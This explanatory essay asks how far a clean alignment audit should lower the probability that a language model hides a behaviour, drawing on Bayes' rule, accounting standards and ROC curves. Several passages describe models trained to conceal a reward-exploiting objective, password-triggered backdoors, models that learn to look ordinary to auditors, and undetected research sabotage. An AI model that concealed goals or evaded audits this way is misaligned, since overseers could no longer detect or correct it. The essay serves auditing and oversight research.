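# Negative assurance and detection in AI audits for hidden behaviour

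## What does it mean for an AI audit to find nothing?

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden behaviour, meaning a tendency or goal that does not show in ordinary use or that the model conceals. Most such audits concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and a natural time to run one is before the developer releases the model. If the auditor finds something, the developer has a definite fault to study and perhaps repair. A clean result, in which the auditor reports no hidden behaviour, is harder to interpret because the model may have none or the auditor may have missed it.

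Suppose a company is about to release a new model and hires an outside auditor, who spends three weeks on it. She talks to it at length, has software question it overnight, examines its internal activity and searches a sample of its training data. She reports that she found no hidden behaviour. A hospital manager who is thinking of letting the model draft letters to patients reads her report. Beforehand, he would have put the chance that something was wrong with the model at about one in ten. Depending on the auditor, her methods and the kind of fault in question, he could be right to lower that to one in eleven or to one in a thousand. The statement that she found no hidden behaviour doesn't include these details, so he can't tell from it alone how far to lower his estimate.

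### What the auditor does for three weeks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the case for looking beneath a model's visible behaviour in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It argued that safety testing mostly checks whether a model ever appears to behave badly. A model that has learned how its testers grade it could pass such tests and still have an objective that nobody intended.

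Anthropic built a model with a known hidden objective so that auditors could practise finding it. In a common stage of training, a second AI called a reward model scores a chatbot's answers as a human judge would, and the training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Anthropic's researchers made up 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that these flaws were real, trained it to exploit most of them, and trained it never to admit its reasons. A user might notice chocolate in the model's sushi recipe, ask why it's there, and get a vague answer about depth of flavour. The user can see the chocolate, but the auditor has to find the objective behind it, which would also explain odd behaviour in places where nobody has looked yet.

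The simplest way to search is to talk to the model. Anthropic's auditors kept lists of odd replies and asked the model to rate its own honesty or malice. They also wrote the start of an answer as if it were the model's private notes, then let the model continue. Another technique is to have the model write both sides of a conversation, since training it to keep a secret as the assistant may not have covered what it writes as the user.

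An automated auditing agent does this work in place of a person. It is an AI model instructed to investigate another model. It chooses questions, reads the answers, follows up on anything strange and writes a report. The auditor can run many of these investigations at once, which a human team could not do by hand.

Auditors can also inspect a model's internals, the computation that produces its text. A language model is a network of simple units, or artificial neurons, and a single neuron rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers therefore use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which describe the network's activity as a set of "features" that are easier to interpret. Suppose the auditor looks at the features that are active while the model writes its strange recipe, and among those for cooking she finds one for errors in reward models. She can test this lead by switching the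 feature off and checking whether the model still puts chocolate in the recipe.

Finally, the auditor can review the training data for documents that might have taught the model the behaviour. She needs the developer's cooperation for this, and it may not work. Anthropic cautions that outside an exercise there may be no small set of documents that fully explains what is wrong with a model.

This covers only part of what people mean by an AI audit. Apollo Research, which audits AI systems for deception and dangerous capabilities, also includes categories for deployment plans, security and governance in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims in general, with access to confidential information, and proposes four "assurance levels" for how much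 confidence an audit gives. Hidden behaviour in the model itself is a narrower subject, and an awkward one to audit because the model may be acting to undermine the audit.

### Right and wrong results

In simplified terms, the auditor either flags the model or reports a clean result, and the model either has the hidden behaviour or lacks it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | The model has the behaviour | The model lacks it |
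|---|---|---|
| The auditor flags the model | Detection | False alarm |
| The auditor reports a clean result | Miss | Correct clean result |

Sensitivity is the probability that the audit flags a model that has the behaviour, and the miss rate is the probability that it fails to. An auditor who would flag 70 out of 100 such models has a sensitivity of 70% and a miss rate of 30%. Specificity is the probability that the audit reports a clean result on a model without the behaviour, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it wrongly flags one. An auditor who wrongly flags 5 out of 100 sound models has a specificity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

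These figures all give the probability of each audit result, given whether the model has hidden behaviour. The hospital manager knows the result and wants the probability that the model has hidden behaviour. His one in ten is a prior, the probability before he takes the audit into account, and the figure he should hold after reading the report is the posterior. The miss rate is easy to confuse with the posterior, which also depends on the prior and on how often the auditor clears sound models. If the miss rate is 30%, the chance that a model with a clean report has hidden behaviour could be far lower than 30%, or higher.

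Nobody can measure an auditor's miss rate on an ordinary commercial model, because nobody knows for certain whether it has hidden behaviours. Researchers therefore test audits on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Anthropic's reward-seeking model is one. In an auditing game, auditors examine models whose true state is known to the organisers but hidden from them. In Anthropic's game, a "red" team trained the model behind an information barrier, and four "blue" teams with differing access to the model and its data investigated it. The organisers then graded each blue team's explanation against what the red team had done.

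That game used only one model, and the blue teams knew that something was wrong with it. Such a design can test whether auditors find a fault they know is there, but it can't measure a false-alarm rate, because no team had the chance to accuse a sound model. To measure that rate, the organisers need clean controls, which are models that they believe lack the behaviour and that go through the same audit without the auditor knowing which they are. The organisers know what they put into a model organism, but they can't be sure that an untouched model is free of every hidden behaviour.

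### Ranking, detection and negative assurance

For the manager's purposes, being a good auditor involves at least three separate abilities, and an auditor may have one without the others.

One is ranking, in which an auditor is given, say, twenty models, some of them bad, and puts them in order of suspicion. She ranks well if the bad models come above the clean ones, which researchers often measure with a score called AUROC. Ranking is useful when a laboratory has many models and time to look closely at only a few. But a ranking doesn't set how suspicious a model must be before the auditor calls it bad, and some model will come top even if all twenty are sound. The hospital manager has only one model and one report, so he has no ranking to consult.

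Detection means flagging a model that does have a hidden behaviour. Apollo Research defends auditing by arguing that audits need not catch everything to be worthwhile, since finding some of the flaws already reduces the risk. This seems right as an argument for running audits, but it gives no support to a clean report. If an auditor catches one bad model in five, each catch is valuable, yet her clean reports should hardly reassure anyone, because four in five bad models would also get one. Apollo Research itself lists false confidence among the dangers of auditing, along with the fact that behavioural tests don't guarantee safety.

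The remaining ability is negative assurance, which for AI audits means how far a clean result justifiably lowers the probability of hidden behaviour. A clean result is evidence of soundness to the extent that sound models get it more often than bad ones do. An auditor who writes "nothing found" about every model never raises a false alarm, but her reports carry no information because bad models get the same result as sound ones. At the other extreme, an auditor who flags every model catches all the bad ones but never issues a clean report for anybody to rely on.

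The strength of negative assurance also depends on the behaviour in question. Suppose an auditor reliably notices models that flatter their users but usually overlooks models that behave badly only when given a rare password. If she finds nothing, the manager has good reason to worry less about flattery but little reason to worry less about password-triggered behaviour. If he fears that behaviour most, he has learned little from the audit.

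An auditor who finds hidden behaviour can usually share the conversation that shows it, and sceptics can rerun it without having to trust her. A clean result gives them much less to check, because a transcript in which nothing happens looks the same whether the model was sound or the questions were bad. Confidence in a clean result therefore depends almost entirely on how the same methods performed on other models where somebody knew whether there was hidden behaviour to find.

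### The accountants' phrase

"Negative assurance" is an accounting term, and accountants use it differently. In a full audit of a company's financial statements, they gather enough evidence to give an opinion. In a review, they do less, mainly questioning management and checking whether the figures are plausible compared with each other and with those from earlier periods.

*Engagements to Review Financial Statements*, an international standard that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has since replaced, required the report on a review to contain a "clear written expression of negative assurance". In substance, the accountant stated that nothing had come to her attention that made her believe the accounts failed to give a true and fair view. The standard required her to use the same threshold for a serious error as in an audit, but accepted a greater risk of missing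 such errors because a review involves less checking.

The board later described the work by its level of assurance. IAASB's *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* (2012) calls a review a "limited assurance" engagement, but still prescribes the old formula for a clean report: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statements are wrong. A full audit gives "reasonable assurance" and ends in a positive opinion. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance work beyond financial statements, came with a framework that gives an example of each form. An accountant with reasonable assurance may write, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law", while one with limited assurance may write only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the entity has not complied. The auditing handbook's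 *Glossary* (2009) calls these the "positive form of expression" and the "negative form of expression".

The two forms of assurance differ in how much engagement risk they allow. This is the IAASB's term for the risk that the accountant expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the accountant must reduce this risk to an "acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the risk may stay higher, so long as the work is still likely to raise the reader's confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Review Engagements 2410 (Revised)* (2026), a draft on reviews of interim accounts, describes limited assurance as "substantially lower" than the assurance from an audit, but gives no figure.

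AI auditors could borrow a warning from American accounting practice. When a company sells securities, its accountants may write a "comfort letter" to the underwriters, the banks that handle the sale, who often ask for negative assurance in it. Under *AS 6101*, a standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, the accountants should make clear in the letter that their procedures may not reveal the matters on which the underwriter wants that assurance. They should also not make a general statement that nothing else of interest came to their attention, because they cannot anticipate everything that would interest an underwriter, and AI auditors make the same kind of general statement when they write "We found no hidden behaviour".

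Anthropic hopes that a mature field of alignment auditing could one day make "positive assurances" about AI systems. An accountant's positive opinion rests partly on a written framework that defines correct accounts, and auditors of AI models have no comparably settled standard for hidden behaviour. For now, negative assurance is closer to what an alignment auditor can honestly write.

But that form is a way of wording a report. The reader learns from it what kind of work the accountant did and how far she is prepared to commit herself, but not what he should now believe. Two AI auditors could sign the same sentence about the hospital manager's model. If one of them has caught nearly every planted fault of the relevant kind in blind trials, with few false alarms, her sentence might reasonably lower his estimate of the chance of such a fault from one in ten to one in a hundred. The manager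 has no measured basis for changing his estimate if the other auditor signs, because she has never examined a model whose true state was known.

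## How much should a clean result lower the probability of hidden behaviour?

Suppose the hospital manager learns that in blind trials his auditor had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. His prior is still one in ten. If she audits 1,000 models like his, about 100 will have a hidden behaviour, and she will miss about 30 of them. She will also clear about 855 of the 900 sound models, so about 30 of her 885 clean reports, or 3.4%, will be for models with a hidden behaviour. After a clean report, the manager should therefore lower his estimate from one in ten to about one in thirty.

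### The update from Bayes' rule

This count is an application of Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. Write H for "the model has a hidden behaviour", not-H for "it has none", and C for "the auditor reports a clean result". P(H | C) means the probability of H given C. The rule is:

P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / P(C)

The same rule holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing the first version by the second removes P(C), which appears in both:

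P(H | C) / P(not-H | C) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(C | H) / P(C | not-H))

P(C | H) is the miss rate and P(C | not-H) is the specificity. The other two fractions are odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. In words, then:

posterior odds = prior odds × miss rate / specificity

For the manager, the odds after a clean result are 1/9 × 0.30/0.95, or about 0.035. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the same probability as before, 3.4%.

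The clean-result likelihood ratio is the miss rate divided by the specificity, here about 0.32. It describes only the audit, and the manager has to combine it with his prior to reach a conclusion. If he had started with a 90% probability of hidden behaviour, perhaps because an engineer at the company had warned him about the model, the same clean report would lower it to 74%.

How low the posterior has to go depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If using a bad model would do L times as much harm as needlessly delaying a good one, it makes sense to go ahead only when the posterior odds that the model is bad are at most 1 to L. Suppose the manager thinks a bad model would be 100 times as harmful as a delay. Starting from odds of 1 to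 9, he needs a likelihood ratio of 0.09 or less. His auditor's ratio is 0.32, so he should wait for more evidence even though her report has lowered his estimate by two-thirds.

### When a clean result is worth nothing, or less

A clean result lowers the probability of hidden behaviour only if the auditor flags a larger share of the models that have hidden behaviour than of those that don't. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the miss rate (one minus the sensitivity) divided by the specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate), so it is below 1 only when the sensitivity exceeds the false-alarm rate.

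The table shows four auditors who each examine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden behaviour.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Clean reports on the 100 bad models | Clean reports on the 900 sound models | Likelihood ratio | Probability of hidden behaviour after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 810 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 95% | 70 | 855 | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 855 | 1.00 | 10.0% |
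| 20% | 70% | 80 | 630 | 1.14 | 11.3% |

A clean report from the auditor with 30% sensitivity lowers the manager's probability of hidden behaviour only from 10% to 7.6%, even though she rarely flags a sound model. An auditor with 5% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags one model in twenty whether or not anything is wrong with it, so her report should not change his estimate at all.

With 20% sensitivity and 70% specificity, a clean report should slightly raise the manager's estimate that the model is hiding something. This can happen if the auditor flags whatever strikes her as odd. Sound models often contradict themselves about their training, refuse harmless requests and produce strange text when asked for their private notes, so she might flag 30% of them. A model whose training taught it to conceal a goal may have learned to give smooth, ordinary answers to the same questions, so she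 flags only 20% of those. If 100 out of 1,000 models are hiding something, she flags 290 models, of which only 20, or 6.9%, are hiding something. The manager would therefore do better with a model she had flagged. Nobody would discover this without testing her on both kinds of model.

Kaur makes a related criticism of reporting only how often an attack on a model succeeds. Suppose three procedures each bring out bad behaviour in 90% of unsafe models, and a new model has a 10% prior probability of being unsafe. If the first procedure also brings out bad behaviour in 10% of acceptable models, its failure on the new model lowers that probability to 1.2%. If the second does so in 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the probability only to 6.9%. If the third does so in 90%, its failure leaves the probability at 10%. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a high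 success rate on unsafe models doesn't by itself make a failed attack reassuring.

The manager therefore needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which means running trials on model organisms and on clean controls. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models with a known problem but almost never report how often their procedures reveal it. If the auditor knows only that her false-alarm rate is below some limit, she can use that limit in the formula. This is cautious because it understates how much her clean result should lower the probability of hidden behaviour.

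Sensitivity usually matters more than specificity for interpreting a clean report. For the auditor with 30% sensitivity, raising specificity from 95% to 100% lowers the posterior only from 7.6% to 7.2%. Raising her sensitivity to 90%, with specificity at 95%, would lower it from 7.6% to 1.2%.

### One prior, two kinds of behaviour

So far the manager has treated hidden behaviour as a single possibility. His 10% probability may cover several faults, some much easier to find than others. Suppose 8 percentage points are for a model that flatters its users, which his auditor catches 95% of the time. The other 2 points are for a model that behaves badly only after a rare password, which she catches 5% of the time. Her specificity is 95%, and for simplicity we assume that no model has both faults.

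| | Out of 1,000 models | Clean reports | Probability before the audit | Probability after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily found behaviour | 80 | 4 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Well-concealed behaviour | 20 | 19 | 2% | 2.2% |
| No hidden behaviour | 900 | 855 | 90% | 97.4% |

Of her 878 clean reports, 23 concern models with a hidden behaviour. A clean report therefore lowers the total probability of hidden behaviour from 10% to 2.6%, but it slightly raises the probability of the concealed behaviour.

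The probability of the concealed behaviour rises, even though the audit found no sign of it, because the auditor flags almost all the flatterers, which leaves each of the other groups with a larger share of the clean reports. She flags 5% of the models with the concealed behaviour and 5% of the sound ones, so a clean report doesn't help to tell them apart, and there are still 45 sound models for every one with the concealed behaviour. The concealed behaviour's share of the manager's total probability of a problem rises from a fifth before the audit to more than four-fifths afterwards.

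Whether this matters depends on how much harm each fault would do. If the two are equally harmful, the clean report cuts the expected harm (probability multiplied by damage) by about three-quarters. If the password-triggered behaviour is ten times as harmful as flattery, the cut is only about a fifth. At 46 times, the expected harm stays the same, and beyond that it rises. Such a ratio is plausible for a hospital, where staff would probably notice and correct letters that flatter patients but might never connect a few dangerous letters with the phrase that triggered them. When the password-triggered behaviour accounts for most of the harm, the fall from 10% to 2.6% hardly matters, and the manager should ask for a separate estimate for the behaviour he fears most.

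The mixture also affects how the manager should read an auditor's record. Suppose her blind trials had included only flatterers. She would truthfully report a sensitivity of 95%, and he would calculate a posterior of 0.6% for hidden behaviour of any kind. The right figure is 2.6%, because a fifth of his prior was for a fault that her trials never covered.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

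Someone who distrusts clean audits might reject all these calculations on the grounds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. On this view, an auditor who finds no hidden behaviour has learned nothing about whether it exists. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) describes two well-known uses of the saying. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it in 2002 when United Nations inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against the argument that there is no intelligent life elsewhere because nobody has found any.

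Stephens argues that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually wrong when somebody has looked for evidence and failed to find it. Suppose someone checks the snow around a cabin for bear tracks. Tracks are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has, so finding no tracks should lower the probability of a visit. The argument requires only that difference in likelihood and some initial uncertainty about whether a bear visited. In an audit, the equivalent requirement is that the auditor is more likely to flag a bad model than to raise a false alarm on a sound one.

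Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives a shorter proof in a passage that the economics site Econlib quotes. The prior is a weighted average of the probability after a flag and the probability after a clean result, so it must lie between them. If a flag would raise the probability, a clean result must lower it. The auditor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18% of models, and half of those are bad. The other 82% get a clean result, and 1.2% of those are bad. Averaging 50% and 1.2%, weighted by how often each result occurs, gives the manager's original 10%.

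The proof doesn't show how much a clean result lowers the probability of hidden behaviour, and Yudkowsky notes that an absence may be very weak evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are bad, and an auditor catches only 5% of the bad ones but never accuses a sound one. She flags five models, all of them bad. Of the 995 she clears, 95 are bad, so her clean report lowers the manager's probability that a model is bad from 10% to about 9.5%. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false here, but a manager who believed it would be off by only about half a percentage point.

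Stephens also describes a case in which finding no tracks leaves the probability of a bear unchanged. The owner of the cabin has a friend staying who likes to cover up bear tracks, so there will be none in the morning whether or not a bear came by. Stephens argues that the owner must reason from everything he knows, including what he knows about the friend. An AI auditor faces the same difficulty if training has taught the model to remove the signs she looks for. General facts about how often faulty models show such signs won't help her if this model would have hidden them.

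The saying is also right about an auditor who never looked. If she didn't test what the model does in Welsh, her report would contain no evidence of bad behaviour in Welsh whether or not the model was sound. The saying is right as a point of logic too, because failing to prove that something exists doesn't prove that it doesn't. Stephens suspects that part of the saying's appeal comes from this logical point and part from medical statistics, where a small trial may fail to find a difference between a drug and a placebo even though the drug works. The chance of missing a real effect depends on the trial's power, or sensitivity, which the reader can't work out from its false-alarm rate.

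### The accountants' formula

Accountants have a well-known formula for the risk that is left after an audit, and their dispute over it turns on the same arithmetic. It starts from three risks that PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines. Inherent risk is how prone a figure in the accounts is to a serious error before anyone considers the company's own controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent or catch the error. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures also fail to catch it. In its simplest form the formula is:

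audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

An AI developer could fill this in with the chances that training produced a hidden behaviour, that its own tests missed it, and that the outside auditor missed it too. PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives a version that splits detection risk between broad checks, such as whether the figures are plausible, and tests of individual transactions. The standard presents this version as a planning aid and warns that it is not a complete mathematical formula.

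If the risks are right, their product is the joint probability that there is an error and that everybody misses it. Someone with a clean report wants the conditional probability of an error given that the audit was clean. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, makes this criticism of one version of the formula. He adds that the conditional probability depends on how often the auditor misses errors and how often the auditor raises false alarms, and the product leaves out false alarms.

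For example, suppose an auditor flags models by tossing a coin, and 10% of the models that reach her are bad. She clears half of the bad models and half of the sound ones, so 10% of her clean reports still concern bad models. Yet multiplying the 10% prior by her 50% detection risk gives 5%, which makes her audit appear to halve the risk. That 5% is the share of all her audits that end with a clean report on a bad model. The product can also never exceed the prior, so it could not reveal an audit like the one in the earlier table whose clean result raised the probability to 11.3%.

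Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, calculated the posterior probability of a serious error after a financial audit finds nothing. He assumed that the company's controls miss 30% of serious errors, the auditor's broad checks miss 40% of those, and the detailed tests miss 25% of the errors that get past both, so all three together miss 3%. He then divided the probability of an undetected error by the total probability of finding nothing at any stage, including when there is no error to find. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, objected that this still assumed no false alarms. He gave the broad checks a false-alarm rate of 5% and the detailed tests a rate of 10%. The table applies each method to three levels of inherent risk.

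| Inherent risk | Product | Posterior without false alarms | Posterior with Kinney's false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.99% | 1.16% |
| 75% | 2.25% | 8.26% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2.97% | 74.8% | 77.6% |

The product is a tolerable approximation when errors are unlikely, because nearly all clean reports are then for sound accounts. It is badly wrong for an auditor who was almost certain of an error and found nothing. She would report a risk of 3% using the product, when she should still think an error more likely than not.

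These posteriors depend on which checks found nothing. Leslie assumes that neither the auditor nor the company's controls found a serious error. Kinney points out that the controls could instead detect an error, and the account could be corrected before it reaches the auditor. Counting those corrected accounts as sound lowers the posterior only from 0.99% to 0.80% when inherent risk is 25%, but from 74.8% to about 4% when it is 99%. The manager of an AI audit should therefore find out whether the developer found and repaired a fault or never found one. If the repair worked, the prior for the model that reaches the auditor is much lower.

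The choice of formula affects how much work an auditor does. Leslie calculated that, with an inherent risk of 75% and a target of 3%, his method required a sample more than twice as large as the multiplying formula did. Woodhead (1992), in *Audit Risk Modelling*, described the profession as split, with the United States and Britain using the multiplying formula and Canada using the Bayesian one.

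Kinney agreed that the simple formula could be improved but thought it less dangerous than Leslie did. He argued that an auditor who strongly expects an error probably wouldn't use the formula to decide whether the accounts are right, but would try to measure the error and have the company correct it. She can still use the formula to see which risks to think about and in which direction each should change her work. This is a fair defence of the formula as a planning tool. Leslie replied that planning and evaluation should rest on the same model, which seems right once there is a clean report for someone to rely on.

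The PCAOB standard calls false alarms "incorrect rejection" and treats them mainly as a matter of efficiency, because an auditor who wrongly suspects an account would ordinarily do more work and reach the correct conclusion. If AI auditors can do the same, their clean reports become stronger evidence that a model is sound. Suppose the auditor with 20% sensitivity and 70% specificity investigates every flag, clears all the sound models and confirms all the bad ones she flagged. She then gives clean reports to all 900 sound models and to 80 bad ones, and the posterior is 8.2% instead of 11.3%. This requires that further investigation can show whether a flag was correct. An accountant can check a suspicious invoice against the delivery records, but an AI auditor with a strange transcript may have nothing comparable to check it against.

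Another difficulty, raised by Leslie, is that all the calculations above sort accounts, or models, into faulty and sound, when errors vary in size. He considered an error-free sample of 115 items, a prior of 50% that the account is seriously wrong, and a tolerable error rate of up to 3%. If every acceptable account is perfect, the posterior is 2.9%. If acceptable accounts instead have error rates spread evenly between zero and 3%, it is 8.3%, because a slightly flawed account is less likely to produce an error-free sample. If every account lies just above or just below 3%, the sample can't separate them and the posterior stays at about 50%. Kinney doubted that such refinements would change sample sizes much, given how rough auditors' estimates are. But an AI auditor looking for flattery can't avoid the question, because most chatbots flatter a little, and somebody has to decide how much counts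 as a fault before the auditor can measure either of her error rates.

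## Can an auditor be good at detection and poor at negative assurance?

An auditor can be right almost every time she flags a model and still give the hospital manager little reassurance when she doesn't flag one. Suppose she flags a model only if it plainly pursues a hidden goal in a conversation, and only after she reruns that conversation to check. She wrongly flags just one sound model in a thousand, so her specificity is 99.9%. But such conversations are hard to get, and she catches only 30% of the models that have hidden goals, so her sensitivity is 30%.

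Among 10,000 models, of which 1,000 are bad, she would flag 300 bad ones and 9 sound ones. A flag raises the manager's probability that a model is bad from 10% to 97%. She would also clear 700 bad models and 8,991 sound ones, so a clean report lowers that probability only to 7.2%.

If an auditor has 30% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, her flag multiplies the prior odds that a model is bad by 0.30/0.001, or 300. Her clean result multiplies them by 0.70/0.999, or about 0.70. She can raise the flag ratio without limit by cutting false alarms, even if she still catches few bad models. But the clean-result ratio can't fall below her miss rate of 0.70, because specificity can't exceed 100%.

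### Ruling in and ruling out

Doctors distinguish between tests that rule a disease in and tests that rule it out. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, illustrate this with two hypothetical tests on a patient who has a 50% chance of being ill. The first has 98% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so a negative result lowers the chance to 2.4%, while a positive result raises it only to 83.1%. The second has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, so a positive result raises the chance to 97.6%, but a negative result still leaves it at 16.9%. Both tests have the same Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), so a doctor who saw only that index couldn't tell which test to use to rule the disease out.

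In clinical testing, the mnemonic SPIN means that a Specific test, when Positive, rules a disease IN, and SNOUT means that a Sensitive test, when Negative, rules it OUT. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, advise against both, because each mnemonic leaves out the other error rate and the prior probability of disease. For example, if 80% of patients have a disease and a test has 80% sensitivity and 40% specificity, a patient with a negative result still has a 67% chance of having the disease.

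They prefer likelihood ratios and report the usual conventions for reading them. A ratio above 10 after a positive result is strong evidence for the disease. After a negative result, a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence against the disease, and one between 0.2 and 0.5 is weak evidence against it. The auditor's flag has a likelihood ratio of 300, far above the threshold for strong evidence. Her clean result has a ratio of 0.70, which falls outside the range for weak evidence.

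### How much sensitivity the manager needs

Even a ratio of 0.1 may not be enough for the manager, since it would lower his 10% only to 1.1%. If he wants 0.1%, he has to go from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 999, which takes a ratio of 9/999, or about 0.009. The sensitivity required is:

required sensitivity = 1 − specificity × (target odds / prior odds)

| Probability wanted after a clean result, from a 10% prior | Ratio needed | Sensitivity needed with no false alarms | Sensitivity needed with 5% false alarms |
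|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.47 | 52.6% | 55.0% |
| 1% | 0.091 | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 99.10% | 99.14% |

To meet the manager's target of 0.1%, the auditor has to catch more than 99 in 100 bad models, even if she never flags a sound one. Most people would call an auditor who catches 95 in 100 very good at detection. But even with no false alarms, her clean report would leave a 0.55% chance that the model is bad, more than five times the manager's target.

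A flag can be convincing even when sensitivity is far lower. If an auditor catches only one bad model in a hundred, her flag can raise the manager's probability that a model is bad from 10% to 99%, provided she wrongly flags no more than about one sound model in 89,000.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

So far the auditors have either flagged a model or cleared it. In practice an auditor often has a degree of suspicion, and somebody has to decide how much is enough to flag the model. Doctors face the same choice with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level tends to be higher in men with prostate cancer. Silveira and colleagues calculate what three cut-offs would mean for a man with a 50% chance of cancer.

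| PSA cut-off (ng/mL) | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Chance of cancer after a positive result | Chance of cancer after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 75.0% | 49.8% |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 6.2% | 76.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 61.1% | 57.7% | 29.9% |

Lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every possible cut-off. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the auditor flags nothing, to the top right, where she flags everything. An auditor who guesses produces the diagonal between those corners.

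AUROC is the area under this curve. It is 1 for an auditor who separates bad models from sound ones perfectly and 0.5 for one who guesses. The area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(S_bad > S_sound) + ½ P(S_bad = S_sound)

Assuming no ties, the curve moves one step to the right each time the falling threshold passes a sound model's score. Its height at that step is the share of bad models that scored above that sound model. The steps are equally wide, so the area under the curve is the average of those heights, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad model outscores a randomly chosen sound one.

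On the graph, the likelihood ratio for a flag is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner to the chosen point, and the likelihood ratio for a clean result is the slope of the line from that point to the top right corner. Someone with a clean report wants the second line to be nearly flat, which requires a curve that gets close to the top edge well before the right-hand side. The area under the curve alone doesn't show whether the curve does this.

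In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors judged whether a researcher had deliberately sabotaged an experiment. Their AUROC was 0.59, not significantly better than chance. When a suspicion rating of 54% or more counted as a flag, they caught 51% of the sabotage, with a 31% false-alarm rate. When the threshold was 30%, they caught 82%, with a 73% false-alarm rate. The lower threshold caught far more sabotage but improved the clean-result ratio only from 0.71 to 0.67. If the prior probability of sabotage were 10%, a clean result would reduce it to 7.3% at the higher threshold and 6.9% at the lower one.

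### Two auditors with the same AUROC

Two hypothetical auditors, A and B, are equally good by this measure. Auditor A gives 60% of bad models a higher score than any sound model and can't tell the other 40% from sound ones. Her AUROC is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.80. Auditor B gives 60% of sound models a lower score than any bad model and can't tell the other 40% from bad ones. His AUROC is also 0.80. The table assumes that each auditor examines 1,000 models, of which 100 are bad, and that A flags only the clearly bad models, while B flags every model that isn't clearly sound.

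| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bad models flagged, out of 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound models flagged, out of 900 | 0 | 360 |
| Probability of hidden behaviour after a flag | 100% | 21.7% |
| Probability of hidden behaviour after a clean result | 4.3% | 0% |

If A flags the manager's model, he can be certain that it is bad, but if she reports it clean, there is still a 4.3% chance that it is bad. A clean report from B makes it certain that the model is sound, while a flag from him raises the chance that it is bad only to 21.7%. B also flags 360 of the 900 sound models, and their developers would have to find another way to clear them.

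A can't make her clean reports more informative by lowering her threshold, because once she has flagged the obvious cases, she can't tell the rest apart. If she flags half of the rest at random, her sensitivity rises to 80% but her false-alarm rate rises to 50%, so her clean-result ratio is still 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. For an auditor of A's type, this ratio is always twice the gap between her AUROC and 1. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, her clean result would leave the manager's probability at 0.22%, above his 0.1% target.

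Alignment auditors seem more likely to resemble A. An auditor who gets a model to reveal a hidden goal can often be nearly certain that the model has it. If she fails, she usually has no evidence that only a sound model would produce. To resemble B, she would need a test that many sound models pass and no bad model can pass.

*On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* describes ROC curves that lean towards the left-hand axis, as A's does, or towards the upper axis, as B's does, and relates these shapes to two Kullback-Leibler divergences. One is the average strength of the evidence (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio) that a bad model's score gives that the model is bad. The other is the average strength of the evidence that a sound model's score gives that the model is sound. Both are needed because evidence can be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

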